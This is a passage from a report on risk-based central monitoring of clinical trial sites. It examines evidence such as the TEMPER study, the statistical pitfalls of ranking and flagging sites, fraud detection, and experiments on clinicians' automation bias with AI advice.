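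The statisticians check the ranking by rerunning the analysis without the laboratory data and without the questionnaires, which shows whether a site's rank depends on one type of data. They also plot data for sites and individual patients, and warn that the clinical significance of an anomaly may not be obvious. An anomaly could come from a badly calibrated thermometer or from fabricated data, which call for very different responses.

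The agency hoped for some of the benefits seen in TEMPER. Applied Clinical Trials reported that the expected gains included detecting anomalous sites that might previously have gone unnoticed. The software may also take on more of the steps between raising a signal and closing it. Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA and CluePoints extend collaboration to enhance clinical trial integrity and safety* (2024) reported that the partners had extended their agreement. They planned to adapt the software to help review and follow up anomalies as well as choose sites, and to explore using machine learning to detect anomalies.

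In June 2025 the FDA announced that its staff were already using Elsa, a tool built on a large language model, to identify high-priority inspection targets. The agency inspects factories as well as trial sites, so Elsa may not be ranking hospitals. But while the statisticians can recalculate a score without the questionnaires, anyone who receives a short list of targets from a language model will find it harder to repeat the analysis that way.

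### What happened in TEMPER's trigger meetings

The trial teams in TEMPER met every three to six months to choose sites for visits. Before each meeting, the software updated the ranking. Across the three cancer trials, the teams held 23 meetings and chose 42 sites.

Diaz-Montana and colleagues write that the scores "informed rather than mandated" the choice of sites to visit. The teams usually chose the sites with the highest scores, but Stenning and colleagues report that they sometimes prioritized other sites because of general concerns. The teams considered facts that the trial database did not contain, such as staff turnover at a hospital or concerns about that hospital in another trial. They also considered how many visits their staff could make. The study kept a record of all the discussions.

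Some of this outside knowledge entered the scores through manual triggers, which supplied 17% of the points at the chosen sites. Not all of those points reflected judgment, since one manual trigger fired when too few consent forms had come back.

Stenning and colleagues also asked the teams which of the chosen sites they would definitely have visited in normal practice and which they would have left for the time being. The sites that missed this cut-off usually had lower scores. The teams were worried enough to pick these sites, but outside the study they would not have had the staff to visit them.

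The teams never changed a trigger's weight, most likely because they made their corrections in the meeting, where they could discuss a particular hospital, and saw no need to alter the formula. But a team that thinks the list gives too much weight to late forms has to remember to say so at every meeting, because the next report will use the same weights. Diaz-Montana and colleagues suggest that with more experience the teams might have adjusted the weights to reflect some of their judgment. That would make the ranking more consistent, but it would also give the team one less reason to discuss it.

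TEMPER is the best-documented example of people using a ranked list of sites without simply obeying it, but it does not prove that they were free of automation bias. The teams knew they were part of a study, the researchers attended the meetings, and nobody asked the teams to choose sites before they saw the list. The teams usually chose the sites with the highest scores, which could mean that the ranking was good, that they deferred to it, or both.

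### The site with 19 signals

De Viron and colleagues describe a clearer example of active review, from a digestive disease trial in which one site had 19 risk signals. The study team closed 15 at once because very ill patients and local protocol rules explained them, and it investigated the other four.

The other four signals concerned missing data and a lack of adverse event reports where the team would have expected them. Three of the four had improved by the time the team closed them, because the site had supplied the missing data and was reporting more adverse events.

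Very ill patients account for many odd results, but they should also have more adverse events, so a lack of reports was, if anything, more suspicious at this site than elsewhere. A hurried reviewer could have missed this and closed all 19 signals because the patients were very ill. A reviewer who trusted every flag would instead have sent the site 15 needless enquiries.

Meanwhile, the site's overall score rose from 1.6 to 3.31 because its patients were still unusual and the statistical evidence of that difference grew stronger as data accumulated. A team that judged its work by the score would have concluded that the site was getting worse, even though its reporting had improved.

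From the outside, closing 15 signals at once looks the same whether a team has assessed them or is just clearing a queue. Here, the team's reasons suggest judgment because they fit those 15 signals and not the other four, and drew on knowledge of the patients and the local protocol. But de Viron and colleagues, most of them CluePoints staff, chose the example, and they do not describe what the team read or how long it took.

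In their other example, from a dermatology trial, the signals had ordinary explanations. One signal concerned a very high rate of response to treatment, which might have passed for good news about the drug but was caused by a data entry error. Another concerned the small amount of the drug that the site seemed to be dispensing. The site monitor checked the weighing technique and the equipment's calibration, and it turned out that the staff had misunderstood what they had to report. Comparing numbers between sites could not have supplied either explanation.

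### Why visits seem to confirm the ranking

Teams mostly learn about the sites they visit, and the ranking determines which sites those are. This makes it hard for them to learn from experience whether the ranking is any good.

Suppose that 60 of a trial's 100 sites have a serious problem that only a visit would reveal, and that the ranking is no better than picking sites at random. The team visits the top ten sites and, on average, finds serious problems at six. This looks like success even though the rate is the same 60% at the unvisited sites, where 54 of 90 have serious problems. To judge the ranking, the team would have to compare the rate of problems at visited sites with the rate at unvisited ones, but its visits reveal only the first.

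Statisticians know this as the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem*, a paper on comparing human decisions with a computer's predictions, uses the example of bail. A court can learn whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases them. The people making the decisions may also know things that aren't in the data. If a TEMPER team visited a hospital because of a worrying phone call and found a serious problem, the credit belongs at least partly to the call, even if the hospital also had a high score.

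Site visits expose commission errors more reliably than omission errors. When the software wrongly flags a site, the site monitor goes there, finds little wrong and reports a false alarm, but when it wrongly passes a site, there may be no visit and no report. A team that adjusts its thresholds from experience will therefore have many reasons to flag fewer sites and few to flag more. Over several trials, this could make the system less sensitive while everyone involved believes it is improving.

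The visits can also affect the scores. A site monitor who finds protocol breaches will record them, and some of TEMPER's manual triggers drew on such records. The visited site may then gain points that an equally careless but unvisited site does not. A visit can also lower a site's score if it leads the site to improve.

The problem becomes worse if a sponsor uses past findings to improve the system. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) examines this in lending, hiring and disease screening, where a model may never receive the outcomes that would correct its mistakes about the people it turns down. Diaz-Montana and colleagues planned a system that would record new triggers at a weight of zero, compare them with visit findings and drop those that predicted nothing. The plan is sensible, but if the old triggers still determine which sites are visited, the team can test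 new triggers only at those sites. It would have little chance of discovering that a new trigger is good at finding problems the old ones miss.

De Viron and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their analysis. It covers only the 1,111 sites that the software flagged and teams followed up, so it can't show how many problems the software missed elsewhere.

The loop is rarely complete in practice. Low-risk sites still get some visits, and participants, staff and inspectors report problems that no score predicted. But visits to low-risk sites are shorter and less frequent, so they don't allow a fair comparison with high-risk sites. TEMPER made that comparison by also sending monitors to similar sites with low scores, and the monitors found serious problems at many of those too.

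## How well do flags and rankings find the sites with serious problems?

Flagged sites probably have serious problems more often than other sites, but the difference is modest, and many of the unflagged sites have serious problems too. TEMPER provides the best evidence because its monitors also visited sites with low scores. Most other studies either follow up only flagged sites or test software on old data where the answer is already known.

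### Visits to sites that had raised no concern

For each of the 42 visits that the trial teams chose, Stenning and colleagues arranged a second visit to a low-scoring site in the same trial. They used an algorithm to look for a site that had a similar number of patients and had been in the trial for a similar time, but whose trigger score was as different as possible. The triggered sites scored 4.0 on average and the untriggered ones 0.8. Monitors usually made the two visits within four weeks of each other and planned the same checks at both, covering consent forms, the pharmacy, the site's files and a few patients' medical records. Nobody told the site staff about the study.

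The researchers graded each problem as critical, major or other. A critical finding was one that could seriously affect patients' rights, safety or confidentiality, or that cast doubt on key data. A major finding could have less serious effects of the same kind, or make some data questionable without changing the trial's results. Several major findings at one site could together count as a critical one. Four experienced trial researchers reviewed every major and critical grade without knowing which sites the triggers had picked. A finding counted only if neither central monitoring nor an earlier visit had already revealed it.

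| Outcome | Triggered visits (42) | Untriggered visits (42) | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new major or critical finding | 37 (88.1%) | 34 (81.0%) | 7.1 (−8.3 to 22.5) | 0.365 |
| The same, without re-consent findings | 36 (85.7%) | 25 (59.5%) | 26.2 (8.0 to 44.4) | 0.007 |
| The same, without any consent findings | 29 (69.0%) | 19 (45.2%) | 23.8 (3.3 to 44.4) | 0.027 |
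| Any new critical finding | 15 (36%) | 8 (19%) | 17 (−2 to 35) | 0.087 |

The first row shows the study's main test, which found no clear difference. The researchers had expected findings at 70% of triggered visits and designed the study to detect a drop to 40% at untriggered ones. But 81% of the untriggered visits produced a finding, so the gap could not have exceeded 19 points even if all 42 triggered visits had produced one. When nearly every site has at least one major finding, counting the sites that have one does little to identify the worst.

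Late re-consent accounts for much of this. When new safety information about a drug arrives, participants may have to sign an updated consent form, and sites were often late in asking them. Because the updates typically described minor changes in side effects, the reviewers recommended a second analysis without these findings before anyone had run the first. That timing makes the 26-point difference more credible than one found by searching through subgroups afterwards, although the study was not designed around this test.

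Critical findings are closest to what a sponsor most wants to know about. They turned up at about twice as many triggered visits as untriggered ones, but there were so few visits that the data are also compatible with no difference. Across all visits, 20 of the 34 critical findings came from adding up lesser ones, and nine of those 20 concerned re-consent. When re-consent findings were excluded, 12 triggered visits and five untriggered visits had critical findings (p = 0.057).

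The other findings included 25 unreported serious adverse events or other notable events, and 12 unreported outcomes that the trials were designed to measure. None of the findings indicated a serious safety problem across a whole trial or a bias between treatment groups. A critical finding can matter greatly to the patients at a site without changing the trial's conclusions about the drug.

The study was limited to three similar cancer trials run by one academic unit. The monitors knew which visits were triggered, and more staff attended those visits and checked more consent forms (a median of 44 against 35). This could have exaggerated the difference between the groups, though the difference was larger when the researchers left out consent findings. The 84 visits also covered only 63 different sites, according to Klatte's *Development and assessment of evidence-based strategies towards increased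 feasibility and transparency* (2022). TEMPER tested triggers that the teams already used, so it doesn't show how well central statistical monitoring or a better set of triggers would have done.

### Seven sites on the list and fifteen off it

Suppose a trial has 100 sites and the team visits the 20 with the highest scores. If TEMPER's rates of critical findings apply to the sites on and off the list, the expected numbers are:

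- on the list: 20 × 15/42 ≈ 7 sites with a critical finding
- off the list: 80 × 8/42 ≈ 15 sites with a critical finding

The list contains about a third of the 22 affected sites, two or three more than the four or five expected among 20 sites drawn at random. That improvement is worthwhile because the visits cost the same either way. But a central monitor who assumes that the sites off the list are fine will be wrong about 15 of them.

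Most affected sites are off the list because most sites are off the list. For the list to contain half of them, critical findings would have to be four times as common on it as off it, and in TEMPER they were not quite twice as common. *Assessing the potential for prevention or earlier detection of on-site monitoring findings* (Cragg, Hurley and colleagues, 2020) reports that the TEMPER trials typically visited less than 10% of their sites in a year, which is fewer than this example assumes. With ten visits instead of 20, the same rates put about four affected sites on the list and 17 off it.

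These figures depend on some generous assumptions. The calculation treats the untriggered sites in TEMPER as typical of all 80 sites off the list, but the algorithm chose them for their low scores and matched them to the triggered sites on size. Sites just below the cut-off might have more problems than these, and very small sites might have fewer, if only because they have fewer records. The calculation also assumes that the team follows the scores exactly and that a visit finds every critical problem. The difference between the two rates is also uncertain. If the true rate were 27% in both groups, which the data don't rule out, there would be five or six affected sites on the list and 22 off it.

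In a later review, *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring*, Cragg, Hurley and colleagues (2021) calculated that TEMPER's triggers had a sensitivity of 52%, because 37 of the 71 visits with a major or critical finding were triggered. This figure is easy to misread. Half of all the visits were triggered by design, so choosing visits at random would have given a sensitivity of about 50%. At the same rates, a trial that visited only the top fifth of its sites would reach 21% of the affected sites, compared with 20% if it chose sites at random.

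### Which triggers were informative

Stenning and colleagues used all 94 visits in the study, including ten unmatched visits to sites with many patients, to test which triggers had predicted problems. Only three were even modestly associated with major or critical findings: slow answers to data queries, protocol breaches, and a "general concern" recorded by a team member. The researchers tested many triggers against several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these associations could be chance. Combining the three triggers predicted problems no better than simply dividing sites into triggered and untriggered. Two other popular triggers, high recruitment and a poor return rate for data forms, had no clear value.

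The researchers could not test the triggers for unusually high or low rates of serious adverse events because too few sites met them. TEMPER therefore provides no evidence on whether a flag for too few reported side effects works, although that flag is the most likely to catch a clinic that records only the side effects patients mention unprompted.

The evidence for human judgment is mixed too. General concern, which was partly subjective, was one of the three triggers with some value. But staff at the trials unit also rated the sites in a questionnaire before the visits, and their ratings had no clear relationship with what the monitors found. This weakens the hope that a reviewer's knowledge of the sites will make up for a weak score. Who did the work at the site seemed to matter. The more of the trial's tasks the research nurse handled, the less likely a major or critical finding was,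 but none of the triggers measured this.

Better triggers may well be possible. Cragg and colleagues (2020) reviewed 312 major or critical findings from the TEMPER visits and asked whether a central process could have prevented or detected each one. They proposed 56 processes and asked trial staff whether they were feasible. They concluded that 306 of the findings (98%) were preventable or detectable in theory. The simplest proposal, a log in which sites record who has re-consented, addressed 163 findings by itself.

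The researchers call this a best-case scenario. Only 19% of the people they asked responded, and nobody has shown that a sponsor could afford all the processes at once. Respondents were also unsure about searching national hospital records for unreported serious adverse events, which might have addressed 24 findings. Still, the exercise suggests that central monitoring could have found much of what the triggers missed if the trial teams had collected the right information.

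### A second test and the Cochrane review

The only other prospective comparison of this kind is *Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits* (Knott, Valdes-Marquez and colleagues, 2015), which tested central statistical monitoring in one large international trial. A senior monitor visited 12 sites chosen for their high statistical scores and nine sites with low scores. Local coordinators had picked the nine because they thought, from experience, that these sites might have problems. The monitor found problems at 11 of the 12 high-scoring sites and two of the nine low-scoring sites.

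This difference is much larger than in TEMPER, which is striking because the software was compared with people who knew the sites. But the study included only 21 sites and has appeared only as a conference abstract. Reviewers also disagree about what the monitor found. Klatte describes the problems at the 11 sites as major or critical, while the 2021 review by Cragg and colleagues counts them as findings of any kind. Both agree that only one of the 12 high-scoring sites had serious findings as the study defined them. The result may therefore show that statistical monitoring is good at finding sloppy practice, which is useful but less than a sponsor might hope for.

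*New monitoring strategies for clinical trials* (2021), a systematic review published by the health research organisation Cochrane, pooled the two studies. Triggered visits were 1.83 times as likely as other visits to produce a major or critical finding, with a confidence interval from 0.51 to 6.55. The interval is so wide mainly because the ratio was about 1.1 in TEMPER but about 4.1 in the smaller study. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as low. They searched the literature up to March 2021 and knew of no similar study under way, and none appears to have been done since.

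The review covers eight studies and five comparisons. Its best evidence, of moderate certainty, is on whether a whole risk-based strategy leaves more problems uncorrected than extensive site visits do, not on how well flags and rankings find problem sites. Two large randomised studies addressed this, and the pooled ratio was 1.03 (0.81 to 1.33), close to no difference. *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) describes one of them, ADAMON. After monitoring, auditors found a major problem in the records of 59.2% of participants under the risk-based approach and 64.2% under extensive visits. In the other study, OPTIMON, the figures were 40% and 34%, and the researchers could not rule out that the risk-based approach was worse by more than the margin they had set.

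These two studies support doing fewer checks, because extensive visits cost up to 3.4 times as much and left about as many problems. They don't show that anyone chose the right sites to visit. A risk-based strategy could match extensive visits even with a poor ranking if extensive visits are bad at correcting problems, as ADAMON's figure of 64.2% suggests they are.

Another study in the review indicates roughly what central monitoring misses without site visits. START, an HIV trial with 196 sites, used central monitoring and checks by local staff, and randomly assigned some sites to an annual visit as well. Major or critical findings were identified for 6.4% of participants at the visited sites and 3.8% at the others. According to Cochrane, none of the missed problems seriously affected patients' safety or the trial's results. The visits cost about $2 million. The review's remaining comparisons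 concerned source data verification and the visits that open a site.

The Cochrane reviewers conclude that mainly central monitoring is promising as an efficient strategy, but that the evidence is limited in quantity and quality. They ask for more research on which triggers identify sites with problems.

### Why ranks are unstable

Even a good measure produces an unreliable ranking if the differences between sites are small compared with chance variation. Suppose each of 100 identical sites expects 30 adverse events over six months. The counts will vary around 30 with a standard deviation of about 5.5 (the square root of 30), so the highest site will have about 44 events and the lowest about 17. The top site will have more than twice as many events as the bottom one even though the sites are identical, and the order will be very different six months later.

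This variation can hide a real problem. If one of the sites fails to record a quarter of its adverse events, its expected count is 22.5 instead of 30. On average, about 13 of the other 99 sites, which record all their events, will still have lower counts. At its expected count, the site's z-score would be about −1.4, so it would be rated green under the usual limit of −2. More data would help, because real differences grow faster than chance ones as events accumulate, but by then the site may have been missing adverse events for years.

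Statisticians have long made the same objection to league tables of hospitals. A hospital's rank by death rate can change a lot from one year to the next even when its care hasn't changed, and for many hospitals the range of plausible ranks covers much of the table. Small hospitals tend to crowd both ends, because a few deaths more or less change their rates a great deal. Ranking trial sites by a simple rate has the same problem. The data inconsistency score has the opposite problem, because it flags large sites for smaller differences, so neither method ranks sites by how badly they are run.

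One alternative is the funnel plot, which shows each site's rate against its size, with limits that narrow as site size increases. Fronc and colleagues describe a version for dropout rates in their review of central statistical monitoring. A funnel plot separates sites whose rates chance could easily explain from the rest, without ranking the first group. It is less helpful to a team that has to choose exactly two sites to visit, which may be one reason ranked lists remain popular.

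Chance also explains why flagged sites tend to improve on their own, an effect called regression to the mean. The site with 44 events was no different from the others, so its expected count for the next six months is 30. If it gets exactly 30, it will seem to have cut its adverse events by nearly a third. With the z-score formula from Gilead's tool, the site starts at 2.6 and is amber. After a year, it has 74 events in total against an expected 60, so its z-score falls to 1.8 and it turns green. If someone had telephoned the site in the meantime, the call would seem to have caused the improvement.

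### Do flagged sites get better?

The largest studies of central monitoring measure improvement after a flag, which makes regression to the mean a serious problem. De Viron and colleagues analysed 1,111 sites in 159 trials on the CluePoints platform. Each site had a data inconsistency score above 1.3 and at least one risk signal that the study team had investigated. By the time the team had closed the signals, the score had fallen below the threshold at 64% of these sites. The score had improved at 83% of the sites, compared with 56% in two older trials without central monitoring.

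The 56% comes from only 43 sites in the two older trials. Three of eight sites improved in one trial, and 21 of 35 did in the other. Trials were not randomly assigned to use the software, so the two groups may differ in the disease, the quality of the sites, and how much data the sites had when the software first flagged them, among other things. De Viron and colleagues acknowledge this and advise caution, though they conclude that the method improves quality.

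There are also two reasons to expect a gap even if follow-up achieved nothing. First, in the monitored trials, the researchers took the final score when the team closed the last signal, and a team may well wait for a score to look normal before closing it. In the older trials, they took it at the end of the study. Second, the monitored group left out sites whose signals the team had dismissed immediately. Many of those sites have unusual patients, so their scores would not be expected to fall. The older trials had no team to dismiss signals, so such sites stayed in the comparison group and lowered its rate of improvement.

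Four of the five authors worked for CluePoints, and three held stock in the company. They measured quality with the company's own score, which a site can lower by becoming more typical without becoming better. More importantly, the analysis covers only flagged sites, so the result would still be 83% even if the software had missed many clinics that failed to report side effects.

An earlier study by de Viron and colleagues looked at nine key risk indicators at 1,676 sites in 212 trials. Of 2,027 risk signals, 82.9% had a better statistical score by the time the team closed them. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of follow-up from regression to the mean. Improvement was most common for late data entry, at 92%. The researchers attribute this to that indicator's use of only the most recent forms, which also lets a chance improvement show up sooner.

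The results for adverse event reporting are harder to interpret. The reporting rate moved towards the trial's average in 58 of 73 cases. Yet in most of the follow-ups, the site monitor talked to the staff and could not confirm that anything was wrong with how they collected adverse events. De Viron and colleagues suggest that the conversation itself made staff more attentive. That is plausible, but the rates would also have drifted back towards the average if many of the flags had been due to chance.

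One case in the study is much more convincing. In the cancer trial where a site had reported no adverse events in 16 visits, the study team retrained the staff. Five months after the flag, the site had reported 12 events over 19 visits, including some that had begun before the flag. Regression to the mean can't explain why old, unrecorded events were now being reported. Counting such recovered events would give a sponsor better evidence of whether its flags find real problems than a falling score would.

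### Counting confirmed issues

Another way to judge the software is to count the real problems it has helped find. Applied Clinical Trials' *A Review of Critical Issues Detected Via Central Statistical Monitoring* (2024) reports 4,857 issues that study teams confirmed in 265 trials on the CluePoints platform, or about 18 per trial. Of these issues, 47.7% were critical. The share was highest for data on tumour response (87.7%) and adverse events (81.8%), and much lower for topics such as medical history.

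These figures are good evidence that statistical monitoring finds real problems in data that matter. But "critical" seems to mean something different here than in TEMPER. It describes how important the data are to the trial, not how serious the fault is, so a small fault in tumour measurements could count as critical. The article also leaves out signals that proved to be false alarms, so it gives no false alarm rate. The software would look very precise if the teams had investigated 6,000 signals to confirm these issues, but burdensome if they had investigated 60,000. The number of problems the software missed is also unknown.

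### Fraud

Statistical monitoring can find fraud, and the stroke-prevention trial is one of the best-documented cases. The fraudulent site had enrolled 438 patients. Most were real people with the disease, but they never received the trial's drugs. The trial's investigators had the site's blood samples tested and found that all the samples were mixtures of blood from a few individuals.

De Viron and colleagues gave the trial's data to an analyst who did not know which site had committed the fraud or what kind of fraud to look for. The software ranked that site second. Its blood pressure readings and laboratory results varied too little, both between patients and from visit to visit, and it had reported serious adverse events but no minor ones. Fabricated data often vary too little, because it is hard to invent numbers that vary as much as real ones.

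The method might also have caught the fraud earlier. The fraudulent site first crossed the threshold in May 1991, when it had enrolled 205 patients. The trial's own team became suspicious enough to examine the site's data in June 1992 and confirmed the fraud a year later. An effective response to the first flag could have spared the trial more than 200 worthless enrolments. But in May 1991 the site ranked only fourth, and the site that later ranked first was innocent. To tell the two apart, someone would have had to check the individual tests and notice that one site had unusual patients while the other had patients who were too much alike.

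The test was also favourable because the researchers chose a trial with a known, large fraud and used cleaned data, which may have made the pattern easier to see than it would have been at the time. The trial's outcome was reassuring regardless of the software, because excluding the site made no material difference to the results.

Tests against other known problems have also produced good but incomplete results. Marler and other researchers from the FDA and a research company (2013) found that central monitoring could identify problems at the same trials and sites as FDA inspections. It identified five of six sites with serious problems, according to a 2021 review by Cragg and colleagues. But inspectors had visited only 21 of the 413 sites, so nobody knows how many of the other 392 the method would have classified correctly.

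Cragg and colleagues reviewed 30 reports on methods for assessing sites during a trial. Of the 21 that tested a method, nine had no information on whether the flagged sites really had meaningful problems. The reviewers concluded that no method had yet proved reliable enough at classifying sites to justify wider use in deciding which sites to visit. They accepted that the same checks are clearly useful for cleaning up errors such as impossible visit dates.

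Fraud poses a further difficulty because it seems to be rare. When researchers tried one model on HOPE, a trial with no known fraud, it correctly passed 178 of the 180 sites tested, an accuracy of 99%, but both sites it flagged were false alarms. In another test, physicians helped to fabricate data for some sites, and the best version of the method caught six of seven. However, fabricated sites made up at most 27% of the sites it flagged in any scenario. A central monitor should take such a flag seriously, but the site is still more likely to be honest than fraudulent.

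## What do experiments show about people who work with automated advice?

In experiments, people often follow wrong advice from software, and they overlook more problems than usual when the software fails to flag them. The size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up. In one experiment, about 4% of army cadets followed a wrong recommendation, while in another, inexperienced radiologists misjudged four in five of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. Good advice usually helps, so the same software can raise average accuracy and still cause errors that people would not have made alone. None of the experiments described here tested central monitors.

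### Flight simulators and the first reviews

The classic experiment comes from aviation research. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flight task. The students had to watch gauges and respond to certain readings while tracking a target. Some had a computer aid that announced when a response was due and what it should be. The researchers told these students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

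When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it made omission errors 41% of the time. Students without the aid missed only 3% of the same events, so the events were easy to notice. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges in front of them contradicted it.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review linked complacency to juggling several tasks, and also concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals. They thought neither training nor instructions could prevent it. Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt (2012) reviewed the evidence with a focus on healthcare and counted "negative consultations", in which someone changes a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the software's advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that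 these made up 6% to 11% of cases. It also cites a pooled estimate that wrong advice from clinical software makes an incorrect judgment 26% more likely. If 20 in 100 judgments would have been wrong anyway, wrong advice raises that to about 25.

The 6% to 11% figures are far below Skitka's 65% partly because they are shares of all cases, including those in which the software was right, while the 65% is a share of the wrong instructions only.

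### Radiologists and pathologists

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known medical experiment. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer. Each mammogram came with a rating that the researchers had made up but attributed to a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

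*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, gives the results by readers' experience. Inexperienced readers were accurate 79.7% of the time with correct suggestions and 19.8% with wrong ones. The other two groups were both right more than 81% of the time with correct suggestions. With wrong ones, moderately experienced readers managed only 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced readers misread more than half of the images that came with wrong suggestions.

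The experiment probably exaggerates the harm in practice. The radiologists did not rate the same images without suggestions, so part of each gap comes from the help they got from correct suggestions. Software in clinical use is also wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, and no patient depended on the radiologists' answers in the experiment.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite error, in which the software fails to mark a cancer. Ten readers from the British breast screening service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts while the researchers tracked their eye movements. On the cancers that the AI missed, Sánchez reports, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI. This is the closest medical parallel to a dashboard that shows green for a clinic that under-reports side effects. The study was small, and the researchers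 deliberately included many more AI errors than a reader would normally meet.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that withholding software's less certain predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led to more false negatives.

Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI system's real estimates, including its mistakes, instead of invented suggestions. Their 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with the AI's estimates on screen. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, because one common genetic test requires that level. In 38 of 560 assisted estimates (7%), a participant who had been correct without the AI gave an incorrect answer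 after seeing the AI's incorrect estimate.

That rate could understate or overstate the effect of wrong advice. The 560 estimates include some where the AI was right or the participant was already wrong, so the rate must be higher among estimates that wrong advice could have spoiled. But nobody repeated the task without the AI. People who estimate the same image twice don't always give the same answer, so some of the 38 may have changed from right to wrong without the AI's influence.

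In another 29 cases the AI moved a wrong answer to the right side, so by this count it did slightly more harm than good. But it also made the estimates more accurate on average. Without a time limit, the mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Better estimates can still lead to worse decisions if the remaining errors fall near a threshold, which is relevant to central monitoring because it uses many thresholds.

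The participants rarely adopted the AI's number. In a statistical model of their final answers, their own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. Suppose a pathologist thinks 20% of the cells are cancerous and the AI says 40%. Ignoring the model's constant term, the final answer would be about 29%, which is over the 25% line even though the pathologist moved less than halfway to the AI's estimate. Psychologists call this pull anchoring. It can be sensible, since averaging two independent estimates of similar quality usually is. But the participants also moved towards the AI when its estimates were poor, though not as far.

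### Doctors advised by language models

A language model explains its diagnosis in fluent sentences, which might make a wrong answer more persuasive than an incorrect coloured flag. Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT in a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. For half of them, the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three of the cases.

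Doctors who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The second group's average includes three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the second group must have scored about 23 points lower on the flawed cases. About 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some doctors in the second group never saw the planted errors.

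The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not that it is worse than no advice. It also does not show that the course was useless, because all the doctors in it had been trained.

In a smaller Spanish study, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The AI produced suggestions in every consultation but displayed them in only some. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8% if not.

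In one small study, doctors agreed with wrong advice more than half the time, but more than two-thirds of that agreement would probably have occurred anyway, because the cases were hard and the doctors and the software tended to make the same mistakes. The remaining 17 percentage points could be over-reliance or chance (p = 0.09). Doctors who could see the advice had a correct diagnosis among their top three more often than those who could not (74.6% versus 62.3%). One of the study's authors works for the company that makes the software.

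Other studies found similar effects but measured them less precisely. In *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 223 health professionals. Correct advice made them far more likely to decide correctly, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without help. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that doctors' answers often stayed the same or got worse after a biased response, even when the doctors could read the model's reasoning. Its estimated odds ratio is 46, but the confidence interval runs from 6 to nearly 5,900, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

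Doctors also probably don't defer to machines more than to people. Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave doctors the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Sánchez reports that it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under either label. A wrong remark from a senior colleague in a trial meeting might do as much harm as a wrong automatic flag.

### Studies that found little over-reliance

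In some experiments, people relied on the software too little. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to use either the usual reference materials or those materials plus GPT-4. The median scores were 74% without the model and 76% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so doctors would have done much better by copying its answers. The researchers did not measure why the doctors gained so little, but it is plausible that they asked the model poor questions or dismissed its correct suggestions.

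Rejecting correct advice was also a more common error than following wrong advice in *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). In the experiment, 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point tried to identify a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Wrong advice was followed by 3.9% of the cadets, compared with 9.0% of 702 people from the general public. The cadets had some education in military technology and AI, which may explain the difference, but they also differed from the public in other ways.

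The largest study in real clinics found no sign that specialists copied from reports written by a chatbot. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals to see a specialist either with or without first talking to the chatbot, which wrote the specialist a report suggesting a diagnosis and tests. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report, and consultations became 29% shorter. A statistical classifier did little better than guessing at distinguishing the specialists' notes on patients who had used the chatbot from their notes on the others.

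This is evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's content, but it is weaker than Tao and colleagues claim when they call it compelling. The chatbot's diagnosis agreed with the doctor's in about two-thirds of the cases they compared, and in those cases a doctor who copied the diagnosis would have left much the same note as one who reached it independently. The researchers planted no errors, and a few copied mistakes would hardly change the notes as a whole. The result makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it doesn't show how the specialists would have responded to a wrong report.

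Differences in participants may explain some of the disagreement between studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and often asked them about subjects they knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their usual kind of work found much weaker evidence or none. However, the breast screening readers were also experts doing their usual work, and they missed far more cancers when the AI missed them too.

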